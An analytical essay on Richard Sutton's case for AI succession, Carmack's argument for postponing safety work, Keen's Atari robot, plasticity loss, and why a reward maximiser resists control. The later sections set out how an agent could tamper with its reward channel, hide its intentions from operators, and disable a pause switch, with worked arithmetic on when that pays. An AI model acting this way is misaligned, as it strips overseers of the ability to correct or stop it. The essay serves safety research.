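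Gillian Hadfield, who moderated the session, has since given an account of cooperation that puts more weight on rules. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) argues that shared judgments and cooperative norms organise human societies and shape what individuals do. She wants AI systems that understand these norms, align with them and adapt as they change. Like Sutton, she doubts that the answer is to extract a list of human values and build it into a machine. But her account requires somebody to design AI that can take part in this cooperation, and that design work is safety research.

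People can also be safe with something they do not control. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, drew this distinction on the podcast Clearer Thinking, using the example of parents, who look after their children without being controlled by them. He hopes that a superintelligence could be safe, but fears that perhaps it could not. His example reverses Sutton's, in which humanity is the parent and should not want an off button. Aguirre makes humanity the child, so its safety depends on whether the parent loves it.

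### Fear and centralised control

At Amii's conference in Edmonton in May 2025, Sutton extended the argument about freedom to politics. Hemmadi's (2025) *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’* reports that he cited calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power as examples of centralised control driven by fear. He compared them to efforts to control populations, such as speech restrictions and tariffs. His alternative was "decentralized cooperation", which Ground News' *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes as people or machines pursuing different goals to mutual benefit.

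The best reason to agree with Sutton is that enforcing a pause takes a lot of power. Somebody would have to find and inspect every large data centre and punish those who cheat. Whoever could do that would also decide who may use the most valuable technology in the world, and might not give the power back. In *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025), an interview by the Bulgarian news agency BTA, Sutton asks who would be in control and suggests that it might be Donald Trump. He would prefer a world like a coral reef or a jungle, where many forces compete and none dominates, and thinks that dystopia follows whenever one entity gains dominant control.

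He said it was "far too early" to regulate AI and asked for "permissionless innovation". He also said that it is reasonable to control one's own life but not other people. Safety advocates can use the same principle, because a company that builds a superintelligence without anyone's permission is making a decision about other people's lives, possibly a much larger one than any regulator would make.

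Sutton's argument about fear is weaker than his argument about the abuse of power. Whether fear is a bad guide depends on the danger, and Sutton thinks this one is small. According to BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*, he said in March 2025 that "the doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown", and that he was more afraid of AI becoming a scapegoat for the world's problems. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, says in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that love, not fear, changed his mind, when he thought about his children and grandchild and realised that they might not have a life in 10 or 20 years.

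This doesn't settle much, because people fear for those they love. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives a better answer in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He finds AI systems scary because something very complex is happening inside them that nobody can fully explain or predict. Sutton could dispute that with evidence about the systems, but calling it fear does not refute it.

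The measures on Sutton's list also differ in how much central power they need. A worldwide pause needs a great deal, but a safety requirement may need no more than lift inspections, which many countries carry out without tyranny. Researchers can also restrain themselves. Sutton, for example, told BetaKit that he would not work on military AI and that "we shouldn't be eager to make force-projecting AI".

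Governments also do not always want the control he fears they will take. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI companies asking for a slowdown while the Trump administration, which had largely resisted binding rules, saw slowing down as itself a threat. Established companies may have selfish reasons to want a slowdown, so their request does not prove that they are right. But these positions do not fit well with a story in which fearful authorities restrain unwilling innovators.

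In the abstract of a February 2026 lecture, *The future of AI*, Sutton objects to "centralized control based on fear/safety", which almost treats "fear" and "safety" as synonyms. But very little safety research involves controlling anyone. A student can test whether a learning agent still accepts correction after a million steps without stopping a competitor's work or restricting access to chips. She could publish the result and let every laboratory decide what to do with it, which is decentralised cooperation. Even if Sutton is right about regulation, his political argument is no reason to leave safety research out of a research programme.

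### The argument for succession

Sutton made the case for succession most clearly in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified, dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
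4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Conclusion: succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable.

Sutton said that all four seem "clear and sure to happen", and Patel accepted them along with the conclusion. The mention of augmented humans matters because a person who gradually adds to her own abilities is a very different successor from a machine that pushes her aside, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either. Sutton was already interested in augmentation in 2022. Amii summarises his keynote from that year as a call to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" more intelligent beings.

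"Inevitable" is also stronger than what he used to say. On slides from about 2015, he asked whether human-level AI would inevitably happen if it was possible, and answered "No", because humanity might destroy itself first. He put the chance that it would happen at 90 per cent. Premise 1 describes the present and is hard to deny. If each of the other three premises had a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be about 73 per cent. That is easily high enough to plan for, but it leaves a chance of about 27 per cent that at least one of them is false.

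The first premise supports the argument less than it seems to. Countries with no common government and little agreement on how to run the world still phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is worth far more than refrigerants, so the comparison shows only that such restraint does not always require unity. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes certain circles for taking the arrival of artificial general intelligence for granted, and calls not building it an obvious, though not easy, solution.

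US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the opposite view in September 2026, saying "We can't pause" because the Chinese won't. This is Sutton's first premise, but Bessent belongs to a government that could do something about it. An official in Beijing could say the same about Washington, and when each side calls the race inevitable because of the other, that belief helps make it inevitable.

Premise 4 is plausible between species but doubtful within one. Humans hold power over chimpanzees, but the cleverest humans don't rule the rest. The premise also conflicts with Sutton's coral reef, a world in which nothing dominates. If the most intelligent things always end up with the power, such a world cannot last once some of its members are superintelligent. If it can last, succession is not inevitable. Sutton could answer that there will be many AIs, which will keep each other in check. That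 would prevent one AI from dominating the others, but people would still be weaker than the AIs and vulnerable to them.

### From inevitable to welcome

Even if the four premises show that succession is inevitable, they don't show that it would be good. Death is inevitable too, and people still care a great deal about when and how they die. In his interview with Patel, Sutton did not argue that succession would be good because it is inevitable. He said the possible outcomes include good, less good and bad ones, and he gave separate reasons for thinking positively about what is coming.

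He said that people have tried to understand themselves for thousands of years, so finding out how intelligence works would be a great success for science and the humanities. That success would be just as great if the new understanding never led to a transfer of power, so it is a reason to welcome the discovery more than the succession.

Sutton next argues from what he calls the point of view of the universe. Dust became stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, as parents do when they have children. AI would begin an age of design, in which intelligent beings understand how intelligence works and can therefore change it deliberately and pass that ability on. Sutton thinks people should be proud to bring this about.

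A later stage of the universe isn't necessarily better, however, since one later stage will be when all the stars have burnt out. Landymore objects that such views treat humans as expendable while assuming that intelligent life has an inherently important role in the cosmos. Sutton's contrast between copying and understanding is also less sharp than it sounds. In his own slides, he recommends "meta-design", in which people design only general principles and algorithms and leave the rest to data and computation. Designers who work this way, as Oak's would, know how their agent learns but, much like parents, don't know what it will come to want.

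He also told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate them, or to be horrified. Patel answered that kinship is not enough, because the Nazis were human too and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton replied that most people have little influence on the world anyway, for instance on who controls nuclear weapons, and that he is open to change because he finds the present state of things "pretty bad". Patel responded that even a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar before the Bolshevik Revolution would have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it.

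This is the best exchange in the interview, and Patel has the stronger argument, because a bad present is a reason to want some change but not to accept whatever change comes. Sutton conceded that people should try to make the future good, but warned against feeling entitled to always have things our way because humans were here first. He thinks people do better to look after their own lives and families, since trying to make the whole future go one way leads to conflict.

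This argument has some merit. Plans for how all of humanity should live have a poor record, and anyone who insists that nothing may ever surpass humans needs to justify that position. But wanting one's family to survive is not entitlement, and Sutton himself recommends looking after one's family.

### What the successor would be like

Sutton has sometimes accepted much worse outcomes than a peaceful handover. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* quotes a 2015 talk in which he asked whether, if "everything fails" and AI kills everyone, it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". In July 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He told Jacobin that biological extinction is not the point, because humanity's understanding, intelligence and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

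The reasoning is that species membership has no value in itself. If people matter because they think, feel and understand, then a machine that does all this better should matter at least as much. Many philosophers would accept that premise, and those who reject it have to explain why the material of a brain should matter morally.

But this supports welcoming a successor only if it has those qualities, which Sutton's account of intelligence does not guarantee. He told Patel that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and that the reward function is "arbitrary". On that account, a system could be vastly more intelligent than people and have the sole goal of moving internet packets quickly. If it replaced humanity, there might be no understanding left that anyone would recognise as humanity's light, and perhaps no experience at all.

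Sutton suggested to Patel, and later to Yicai, that an agent should also be rewarded for learning. A curious successor is more appealing than an incurious one, but someone would still have to build in the curiosity and check whether it lasted.

Uncertainty about consciousness weakens the case for succession more than the case for caution. Clark says his concern does not depend on whether AI systems are truly self-aware, since an unpredictable system can do harm either way. But Sutton's comfort about extinction depends on humanity's consciousness going on in the machines, which is uncertain if nobody knows whether they feel anything.

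It would be unacceptable to kill the people alive now, even if their successor were wonderful. Children succeed their parents without killing them. Landymore quotes Sutton as saying that "it would be OK" if it were really true that humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. Sutton does not say who would decide whether that was true, and the people in the way would be unlikely to consent to being killed.

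### Consent

Patel's last comparison in the interview was with raising children. He said that parents should not plan their children's careers but do try to give them good values, and that people could do the same for AI. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said that parents can still teach honesty and a refusal to take part in harmful things without settling the nature of morality. Sutton restated this as teaching general principles and added the condition that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called "a very important point".

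It is hard to reconcile with the rest of his position. If succession is inevitable, people cannot prevent it by refusing, and if innovation needs no permission, nobody has to ask them. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer whom Landymore quotes, says that a small number of influential AI researchers believe humans should get out of the way, but agreement among so few people would not amount to humanity's consent.

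Sutton could mean, more modestly, that each person should be able to decline the new world and go on living as before. Augmentation could meet this condition fairly easily, as long as people who refuse it do not starve. A takeover by independent AIs could meet it only if the AIs respected every refusal, even when the person refusing held land or energy they wanted. Sutton's principle therefore depends on how the AIs behave, and someone would have to find out how to build agents that respect refusals and keep doing so as they learn.

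### Which premises would make safety research unnecessary

Safety research would be pointless if any one of three beliefs were true. The first is that sufficiently intelligent agents can be relied on to treat people well without anyone working on it. The second is that nothing people do now can affect how succession turns out. The third is that human survival does not matter and any more intelligent successor is bound to be worth having.

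Sutton's premises about the future of power include none of these beliefs. He thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible, says that people should try to make the future good, and once called for mechanisms to ensure it. His remarks about extinction come closest to the third belief, but they are hypothetical, and he contradicts that belief by requiring that change be voluntary. The cooperation analogy comes closest to the first belief, but it weakens as the gap in power grows.

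His moral objection to servitude rules out research whose only purpose is to keep minds with interests of their own obedient forever, but it doesn't rule out most other safety research. People would still need to know whether an agent has interests, whether its offers to cooperate are sincere, and how to stop it if it turns out to be dangerous before anyone can answer the first two questions.

Sutton described one such problem to Patel, although his worry was for the AI. He said a future AI might send out copies of itself to learn new things and then merge what they had learned into its own mind. The imported material could contain viruses or "hidden goals" and could change or destroy the mind that took it in. He expects this to become a big concern and asked how cybersecurity could work then. Both the AI and the people living alongside it would want a way to inspect a learned system for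 goals that nobody intended it to have.

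## The case that safety work can wait

Someone who wants people to stay in charge of AI permanently can still think that the Alberta Plan is right to leave safety out for now. The argument is that the agents it describes are a long way off and will start out weak, that their dangers will show during development, and that nobody can secure a design that does not exist yet. John Carmack, whose company Keen employed Sutton for almost three years, has defended much of this argument.

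### What Carmack said

eMarketer's *Startup Keen Technologies raises $20M to advance controversial AGI* quotes Carmack as saying of AI ethics, "I really stay away from any of those discussions". eMarketer took the quotation from Salon. It comes originally from the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack*, an interview of more than five hours from August 2022.

Fridman had just argued that an AI that is a being, and not just a tool, should be free to leave people who treat it badly. Carmack replied that cruelty to robots disturbed him, but that people becoming attached to simple machines might be more dangerous. The remark about ethics came next, so it was at least partly about how people should treat AI. eMarketer contrasted it with researchers' objections to moving fast and breaking things, which makes it sound more like indifference to harm.

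Carmack turned to safety in his next sentence, which eMarketer left out. He called it "just premature". He did not expect a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from modest ability to overwhelming power, so he thought there would be time to debate safety "when we know the shape of what we're debating". He would not put his own money into safety because he did not think it was a problem yet. But he said that once researchers have an agent comparable to a "learning disabled toddler", they "should really start talking about some of the safety and ethics issues".

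Carmack does not deny that safety will matter. He stated the main objection to waiting, which is that people need to start early because they are slow to reach agreement or even come up with ideas, and responded, "maybe that's true".

His case against a fast takeoff is mostly about hardware. He expected the first human-level agent to need thousands of GPUs, and data centres take years to build. The agent's software would be suited to one particular arrangement of GPUs, so it could not simply copy itself elsewhere. If it were spread over a million phones, it might run at a thousandth of the speed because the connections between them are slow. He also expected ability to rise smoothly, starting with animal-like behaviour. And developers, unlike parents raising a child, could restore an earlier copy of the agent or try the same lesson in two different ways.

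In later remarks, Carmack said little about danger and neither repeated nor withdrew what he had said in 2022. In Dallas Innovates' 2023 *Exclusive Q&A*, he was confident that "welcoming artificial beings into our community" would greatly speed up human progress. In April 2025, in a passage that Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, he left open whether AI would mean more or fewer jobs for game developers, but argued that refusing power tools because they take people's jobs is not a winning strategy. Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots* quotes his suggestion that anyone who thinks AGI with a body is "right around the corner" should ask a dancing humanoid robot to learn an obscure video game with a joystick.

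Carmack's change of direction is a good argument for waiting. He told Fridman that simulated worlds offer much of the value of real ones, and that anyone who insists on giving an AI a body is "tying a huge weight to their ankles". By 2025 his company, Keen, was teaching a robot to play Atari. A safety researcher who had spent those years preparing for Keen's simulated agents would have had to redo some of that work.

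### Keen's Atari robot

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), whose five authors include Sutton and Carmack, describes the robot. A camera films a small screen showing an Atari game, a computer chooses one of eighteen actions, and three motors push an ordinary Atari joystick and its button. The equipment costs less than $1,000. It takes about 165 milliseconds to respond, roughly as long as a person, not counting any time the agent needs to choose an action.

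The agent learned six games from scratch, including *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*. Javed and colleagues ran it on each game four or five times, for five and a half hours per run. It improved at all six, and nobody had to step in during the total of about 145 hours. This is impressive engineering, but the agent is far from Oak. It learns partly from a store of past experience, which Oak Lab wants to do without, and it sets itself no subtasks.

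In a second experiment, agents learned for six hours on one robot and then played on another of the same design. They did worse on all six games. In *Pong*, the agent moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. Javed and colleagues let agents keep learning on the new robot in two of the games, and their play improved. This is good evidence for continual learning. It also shows that behaviour tested on one machine may not carry over to a nearly identical one, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about the dangers of strong agents by watching weak ones.

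The history of the robot's faults fits Carmack's view better. Screws came loose, plastic gears wore out and jerky movements damaged the joystick. The team smoothed the movements, but with the new settings a stuck motor could draw so much current that someone had to restart it by hand. They fixed this with a "high-current reflex", separate software that commands the motor to hold its position and cuts its torque for a millisecond whenever the current passes 1,200 milliamps. Nobody could have designed this reflex before the robot existed, and it works whatever the agent has learned.

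These faults were easy to learn from because they were visible, did little harm, and no part of the system gained by hiding them. Reward tampering might be different. The Atari agent reads its reward through the camera, from square markers beside the game that stand for +1, 0 or −1. An agent with hands might learn to hold up the marker for +1. The Atari agent can only work a joystick, so 145 hours without tampering don't show what it would do with more freedom.

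### Networks that stop learning

The group's best-known experiments suggest that lifelong agents are still some way off. Besides forgetting old knowledge, a network can lose plasticity, its ability to learn anything new. In the 2024 *Nature* paper *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues found that standard deep-learning methods gradually lose plasticity until they learn no better than a shallow network, one with very few layers.

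*More on Continual (Never-Ending) Reinforcement Learning*, a set of course slides from McGill University, describes three of the tests. In the first, a network trained on up to 5,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell one kind of photograph from another. With backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, its accuracy fell over successive tasks. Some common refinements made the decline worse.

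In another test, a network with 18 layers began with five classes of picture and received five more at a time until it had to distinguish a hundred. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The original network eventually fell behind, and many of its units had gone dormant (active less than 1 per cent of the time). The third test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that earned reward for moving forward while the friction of the ground kept changing. Networks trained with standard methods also lost their ability to adapt in this test.

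The remedy was continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a few of the network's least useful units. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), a study of learning on robots, explains how it finds them. For each unit *i*, the algorithm keeps a running score of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

uᵢ ← η uᵢ + (1 − η) |hᵢ| Σₖ |wᵢₖ|

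Here hᵢ is the unit's current output, the wᵢₖ are the weights on its outgoing connections, and η, slightly below 1, sets how slowly the score changes. Units with the lowest scores get fresh random weights, unless they are too new to have become useful. Continual backpropagation beat every other method in both picture tests. In the ant test, combining it with a penalty on large weights worked best.

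Two papers from 2026 suggest that the severity of the problem depends on how the environment changes. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* objects that most studies of plasticity loss switch abruptly between tasks, whereas real environments often change gradually. Blending each task into the next greatly reduced the loss of plasticity. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* reports that adding continual backpropagation to a learning algorithm generally did not improve performance when simulated robots faced more natural, continuous change. The bottleneck there seemed to be stability, the ability to retain what has been learned.

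Continual backpropagation, which belongs to Step 2 of the Alberta Plan, first appeared in 2021, and five years later researchers still disagree about when it helps. This pace suggests that the programme is not about to produce a superintelligence, although one good idea could speed up several steps at once. An agent that can no longer learn cannot move far from the behaviour its developers tested, and the same research is removing that limit.

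### The forecasts

Carmack and Sutton have given several dates:

- In August 2022 Carmack told Lex Fridman Podcast listeners that he put the chance of "signs of life" of AGI by 2030 at 55 to 60 per cent, up from 50 per cent a couple of years earlier.
- In 2023 he told Dallas Innovates that the chance was perhaps 60 per cent by 2030 and 95 per cent by 2050.
- In September 2023, when he and Sutton set their 2030 target for a prototype, he said that something "really big and important" would be publicly visible in six to eight years, according to Thubron, in *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030*. That means 2029 to 2031.
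- Sutton's "5, 10 or even 20 years" for AGI, which 胡 reported from his lecture of 19 July 2026, means between 2031 and 2046.
- On the same day he told Yicai and other media that the industry's median estimate was 2040, but that it could come 10 years earlier or 20 years later.

Carmack and Sutton were forecasting different things. Carmack uses "signs of life" to mean a being that most people would recognise as intelligent and conscious, though it may not have a great economic effect. Sutton was talking about general intelligence itself. But Carmack also treats an agent at the toddler stage as the signal to start safety work. By his own 2023 estimate, that work would more likely than not have to start by 2030, about four years away.

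Sutton's later dates are hardly more reassuring. Anyone who takes 2040 as the middle of the range and puts off safety work until the late 2030s would be unprepared if AGI arrived in 2031, which Sutton considers possible. Carmack also told Dallas Innovates that AGI was "essentially inevitable" and that his talent lay in bringing such things forward in time. If he does that with AGI, everyone else will have less time to prepare.

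### Lead times

Suppose that safety research begins when the first toddler-like agent appears. This works only if

D ≥ L,

where D is the time from that agent to one that could do serious harm, and L is the time people need to develop safety methods, test them and get developers to use them. A distant arrival date doesn't help, since the clock starts only when the first agent appears.

Carmack's points about hardware are reasons to expect a long D. Data centres take years to build, but many already exist to run language models, and a new kind of agent might be able to use some of them. Oak Lab hopes its 20-watt agent will remove the bottleneck altogether. According to Constantin, the lab says its methods need orders of magnitude less computation than today's. If it succeeded, Carmack would lose his main reason for expecting a slow takeoff.

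Carmack also told Fridman that once there is a toddler-like agent, developers can "deploy an army of engineers" and education specialists to find the best curriculum for it, and the rest is "a done deal". This weakens his argument for waiting, because safety researchers would be starting from nothing while the best-funded part of the programme was speeding up.

Nobody knows how long it would take to develop safety methods and get them adopted. Five years after the first version of continual backpropagation, researchers still debate when it works, even though it has a clear measure of success. Safety methods often lack such a measure, and rival companies also have to adopt them. If safety work took five years and agents became dangerous two years after it began, the world would spend three years with dangerous agents and no tested way of keeping them safe.

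How much this matters depends on whether people would get a second try. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, thinks they might not. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes this along with his warning that most people could then die. Keen's engineers could replace a broken plastic gear with a metal one, but if Christiano is right, people could not recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

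Carmack accepts long odds in his own work, and told Dallas Innovates that a chance of "a couple percent" at something worth trillions is not a bad bet. A 2 per cent chance at $1 trillion is worth $20 billion on average, a thousand times the $20 million that Keen had raised. By the same arithmetic, a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion would justify spending a great deal to prevent it. He could reply that money spent on AGI research raises the chance of success, whereas money spent on safety today achieves nothing. His argument therefore depends on whether useful safety work is possible now, and the size of the danger doesn't settle that question.

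Some safety work isn't possible yet, because nobody can check the code of an Oak agent before it is written. But Sutton and colleagues published the agent's main features in 2022: it will maximise a reward, keep learning and set its own subtasks. Researchers can study each of these in small agents that already exist, perhaps even on Keen's cheap robot. Keen, which Lex describes as a team of six, could reasonably leave this work to others, but somebody still has to do it.

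### Choices that are hard to undo

Carmack thinks the program for AGI will be tens of thousands of lines long, short enough for one person to write. This suggests that developers could add safety later by rewriting it. But he also told Fridman that such a program would fit on a thumb drive and anyone could steal it. A thief would still need a data centre and a long time to train the agent, but the original developers could not add a safeguard to the stolen copy.

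Even without theft, changing an agent that has learned for years would be far harder than changing its code. Its skills and concepts would have developed to suit its original reward and way of learning. If developers found that a different kind of reward was safer, they might have to discard much of that experience and start again while a competitor kept going. Restoring an earlier copy, which Carmack rightly counts as an advantage, helps only if the fault arose during training and the developers know roughly when, since a fault in the design would be in every copy.

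### Language models could get there first

Agents that learn continually may not come from Alberta. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) is about whether size protects language models from the problem that Dohare and colleagues found. Javed conceded that Cursor's model updates are already a form of continual learning.

A language model that kept learning while in use would skip Carmack's toddler stage, because it would start with everything it already knew, including how to write software. Axios describes large gains within a single year in how independently language models act, how well they hack and how much they speed up AI research. Sutton and Carmack both doubt that today's language models will lead to general intelligence, and if they are right, this route may stall. But continual learning could make a capable model harder to oversee well before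 it became generally intelligent.

Sutton told Yicai that the spread of AI agents gives the industry a chance to return to learning from experience, and that he expects this approach to be as widely accepted in about eight years as language models are now. If that happened, several well-funded groups would be building such agents, and the slow progress of one small laboratory would be a poor guide to how much time is left for safety work.

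### What would show that waiting is safe

Good evidence for waiting would have to show that D is long. Researchers could track how much ability continual learners gain each year and how much computing power this takes. Slow, steady growth over several generations of agents would support Carmack's view, especially if it continued after large companies joined the research, while a jump after a single new algorithm would count against it.

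It would also help to know whether problems in weak agents predict problems in stronger ones. A team could test small agents for reward tampering and resistance to correction, use the results to predict what larger agents would do, and then check those predictions. If the predictions proved correct several times in a row, with agents free enough to misbehave, there would be much less need to prepare for dangers nobody had seen. The *Pong* agent that kept missing the ball on an identical robot suggests that such predictions will not be easy.

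Finally, waiting is safer if people start safety work when the signal comes. Carmack and Sutton said in 2023 that they would document signs of life. When Fridman asked whether people would recognise something of this kind, Carmack answered that some never will and that he doesn't care. He ought to care for the sake of his own proposal, because a company that cannot say which behaviour would count as a sign of life can always decide that it has not seen one yet. Keen and Oak Lab could each publish a list of such behaviours now and name who will begin the safety work when an agent first shows them.

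## Why safety researchers think a reward maximiser is hard to control

Keen's Atari robot cannot touch the markers that give it its reward. A router might be able to reach the clock that measures its delays, and a more capable agent could reach much more. Safety researchers worry that an agent built to maximise reward would gain by taking control of whatever produces the reward. It would also gain by preventing people from stopping it, because a stopped agent receives no reward. This could happen even if the agent is not hostile and its designers chose a sensible task.

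The most careful version of the argument is in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022). Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter stated its conclusion in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, writing that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would "likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

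### The box and the camera

Cohen explained the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The example assumes that the problem of choosing a good reward is already solved.

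Two explanations of the reward fit everything the agent has seen so far: reward equals either the number on the box (the "distal" explanation) or the number the camera sees (the "proximal" one). Their predictions differ only if something comes between the box and the camera, so a curious agent could test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward would then be 1 whatever the box displayed, and the agent would have ruled out the distal explanation. From then on, its best plan would be to control what the camera sees.

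One of the podcast's hosts asked whether the designers could hold up such papers during training and signal that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the agent could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the "doesn't count" button, which is only slightly more complicated than the earlier explanation. He thought it worth finding out whether many such moves could make the proximal explanation too complicated for the agent to consider. Having people type in the reward doesn't help by itself either, because their ratings also reach the agent through a keyboard and a wire.

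Cohen expects the agent to do something worse than sit uselessly but harmlessly holding a piece of paper, because somebody might take the paper away. Even with its reward almost secure for the next million years, the agent would keep working to cut the risk of losing it from one in a million to one in ten million.

People who might interfere are a much larger risk than that, and the reward maximiser could use the energy they grow food with to guard the camera.

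### Six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen defends one by one in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In simplified form, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing the cost of finding something out against the benefit.
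3. It has no strong bias against the idea that reward comes from the physical channel that delivers it.
4. It can test that idea cheaply.
5. If its range of actions is rich enough, it can probably achieve anything that theory does not rule out, including control of its reward.
6. It can probably beat a weaker player at any game that it is possible to win. Here the weaker player is humanity.

The design of the Alberta Plan's base agent fits Assumption 1 well. The agent isn't given a description of its world, so its transition model has to learn from experience what brings reward. Whether the agent's hypotheses would ever be as good as a person's depends on how far the research gets.

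Assumption 2 fits less well. Sutton and colleagues expect the model in their first prototype to be an expectation model, a sample model or something in between. An expectation model gives one average prediction for each situation. An agent with only this kind of model could not compare two explanations and notice that they disagree, so it would not plan the experiment with the paper. Step 9 has "exploration" in its title, but its text is almost entirely about which imagined situations to plan from. Cohen thinks it is hard to act very competently without reasoning about what to find out. If he is right, the Alberta researchers will have to add this ability eventually. Until then, an agent could still tamper by accident and learn from the result.

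Cohen accepts that Assumption 3 fails for a chess program that has only ever seen chessboards, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is a far simpler explanation than one involving a planet with a computer on it. This exception would not apply to an Alberta agent, which starts from a simple, general design in a vastly more complex world. The agent's limited capacity might delay the problem, though. Oak keeps only features that prove useful, and while the reward channel works normally, a feature representing the channel adds nothing to what the task already predicts, so the agent might discard it. The delay would last until the channel first malfunctioned, which will probably happen at some point if the agent runs for years.

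The plan comes closer to guaranteeing Assumption 4 than any of the other assumptions. Experimenting sacrifices much of the reward that counts for an agent that maximises only the next few rewards, and an agent that has stopped learning can't experiment at all. The Alberta agent learns at every time step, and from Step 5 onwards the plan uses average reward, which one-off losses of reward don't affect.

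Whether Assumption 5 holds depends on what people connect the agent to. A router that can only choose an outgoing line has few ways to interfere with anything, but an exo-cortex has many if its partner acts on its advice. Cohen has designed a system meant to make the assumption false, in which the agent and its operator share a sealed room and the agent maximises only the reward that arrives before the door opens. The Alberta Plan includes no such restriction, but it does not rule one out.

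Assumption 6 is only about ability, and Cohen does not claim that human-level agents would meet it. His essay puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 39 per cent or more, using figures he calls deliberately optimistic. These figures are guesses, and the argument is more useful for showing where a design could make an assumption fail. Sutton and colleagues could do this most easily with Assumption 4, by giving the agent a short horizon, but they have chosen a long one.

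### Bears and off switches

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare a reward-maximising agent to a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but a grown grizzly may realise that it can just take the fish. A computer stores an agent's reward as a number in memory. An agent that understood this could conclude that all its past successes had led to a high number there, and that changing the number directly would get it more reward than doing what people ask.

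Operators who noticed an agent tampering with its reward would switch it off, so the agent would do better to hide its intentions until it was strong enough to stop them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the mere prospect of future tampering gives an agent reason to preserve itself and deceive people now. They call tampering the optimal policy under "mild assumptions", citing Cohen's paper. Cohen is one of their co-authors, so the citation isn't independent support. They say that the likelihood of a catastrophe is very hard to determine, and base their case for caution on how severe it would be.

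Safety researchers have to explain why an agent that never had the chance to tamper during training would do so afterwards. They answer that it could work out the advantage by reasoning. An Alberta agent hardly requires this explanation, because it has no separate training period. Whenever it first got the chance to tamper, it would learn the advantage directly from the reward it received.

An agent with no interest in tampering can also have reason to avoid being stopped. Cohen said that even an agent convinced of the distal explanation, and so trying to make the world better, might seek power to make sure things went well.

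### What a pause costs

An example with invented numbers shows how the plan's choice of average reward affects this incentive. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it runs and 0 while its operators pause it, which they do 10 per cent of the time. It could permanently disable the pause at a one-time loss of 50 units of reward.

If it leaves the pause alone, it averages 0.9 per step. If it disables the pause at the start, its average over T steps is

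(T − 50)/T = 1 − 50/T.

This rises above 0.9 after 500 steps and then approaches 1.0. In the long run the effect of the loss shrinks to zero, and would even if the loss were 50 million.

With discounting, the agent gains 0.1 per step on average, and the discounted total is

0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 this comes to 10, which is less than 50, so the agent does not gain by disabling the pause. At γ = 0.999 it comes to 100, so the agent does gain. The break-even point is γ = 0.998. Discounting therefore does not guarantee safety, but it lets designers make the agent more short-sighted by lowering γ, and average reward has no such parameter. When a host of Hear This Idea asked about sums of reward, Cohen said that average reward would leave his argument basically unchanged, but that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave this way.

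The example also depends on the agent having to disable the pause only once. If the operators repaired it every 400 steps, the agent would lose 50 in reward each time to gain 40, and would do better to leave the pause alone unless it could also prevent the repairs.

The gain from disabling the pause depends even more on how the designers count time. If paused time doesn't count, the agent averages 1.0 whether or not it disables the pause, so the gain disappears. With discounting, disabling the pause would leave the agent 50 worse off. Research on interruptibility explores more general versions of this design choice. The Alberta Plan doesn't discuss pausing, so it leaves the choice open.

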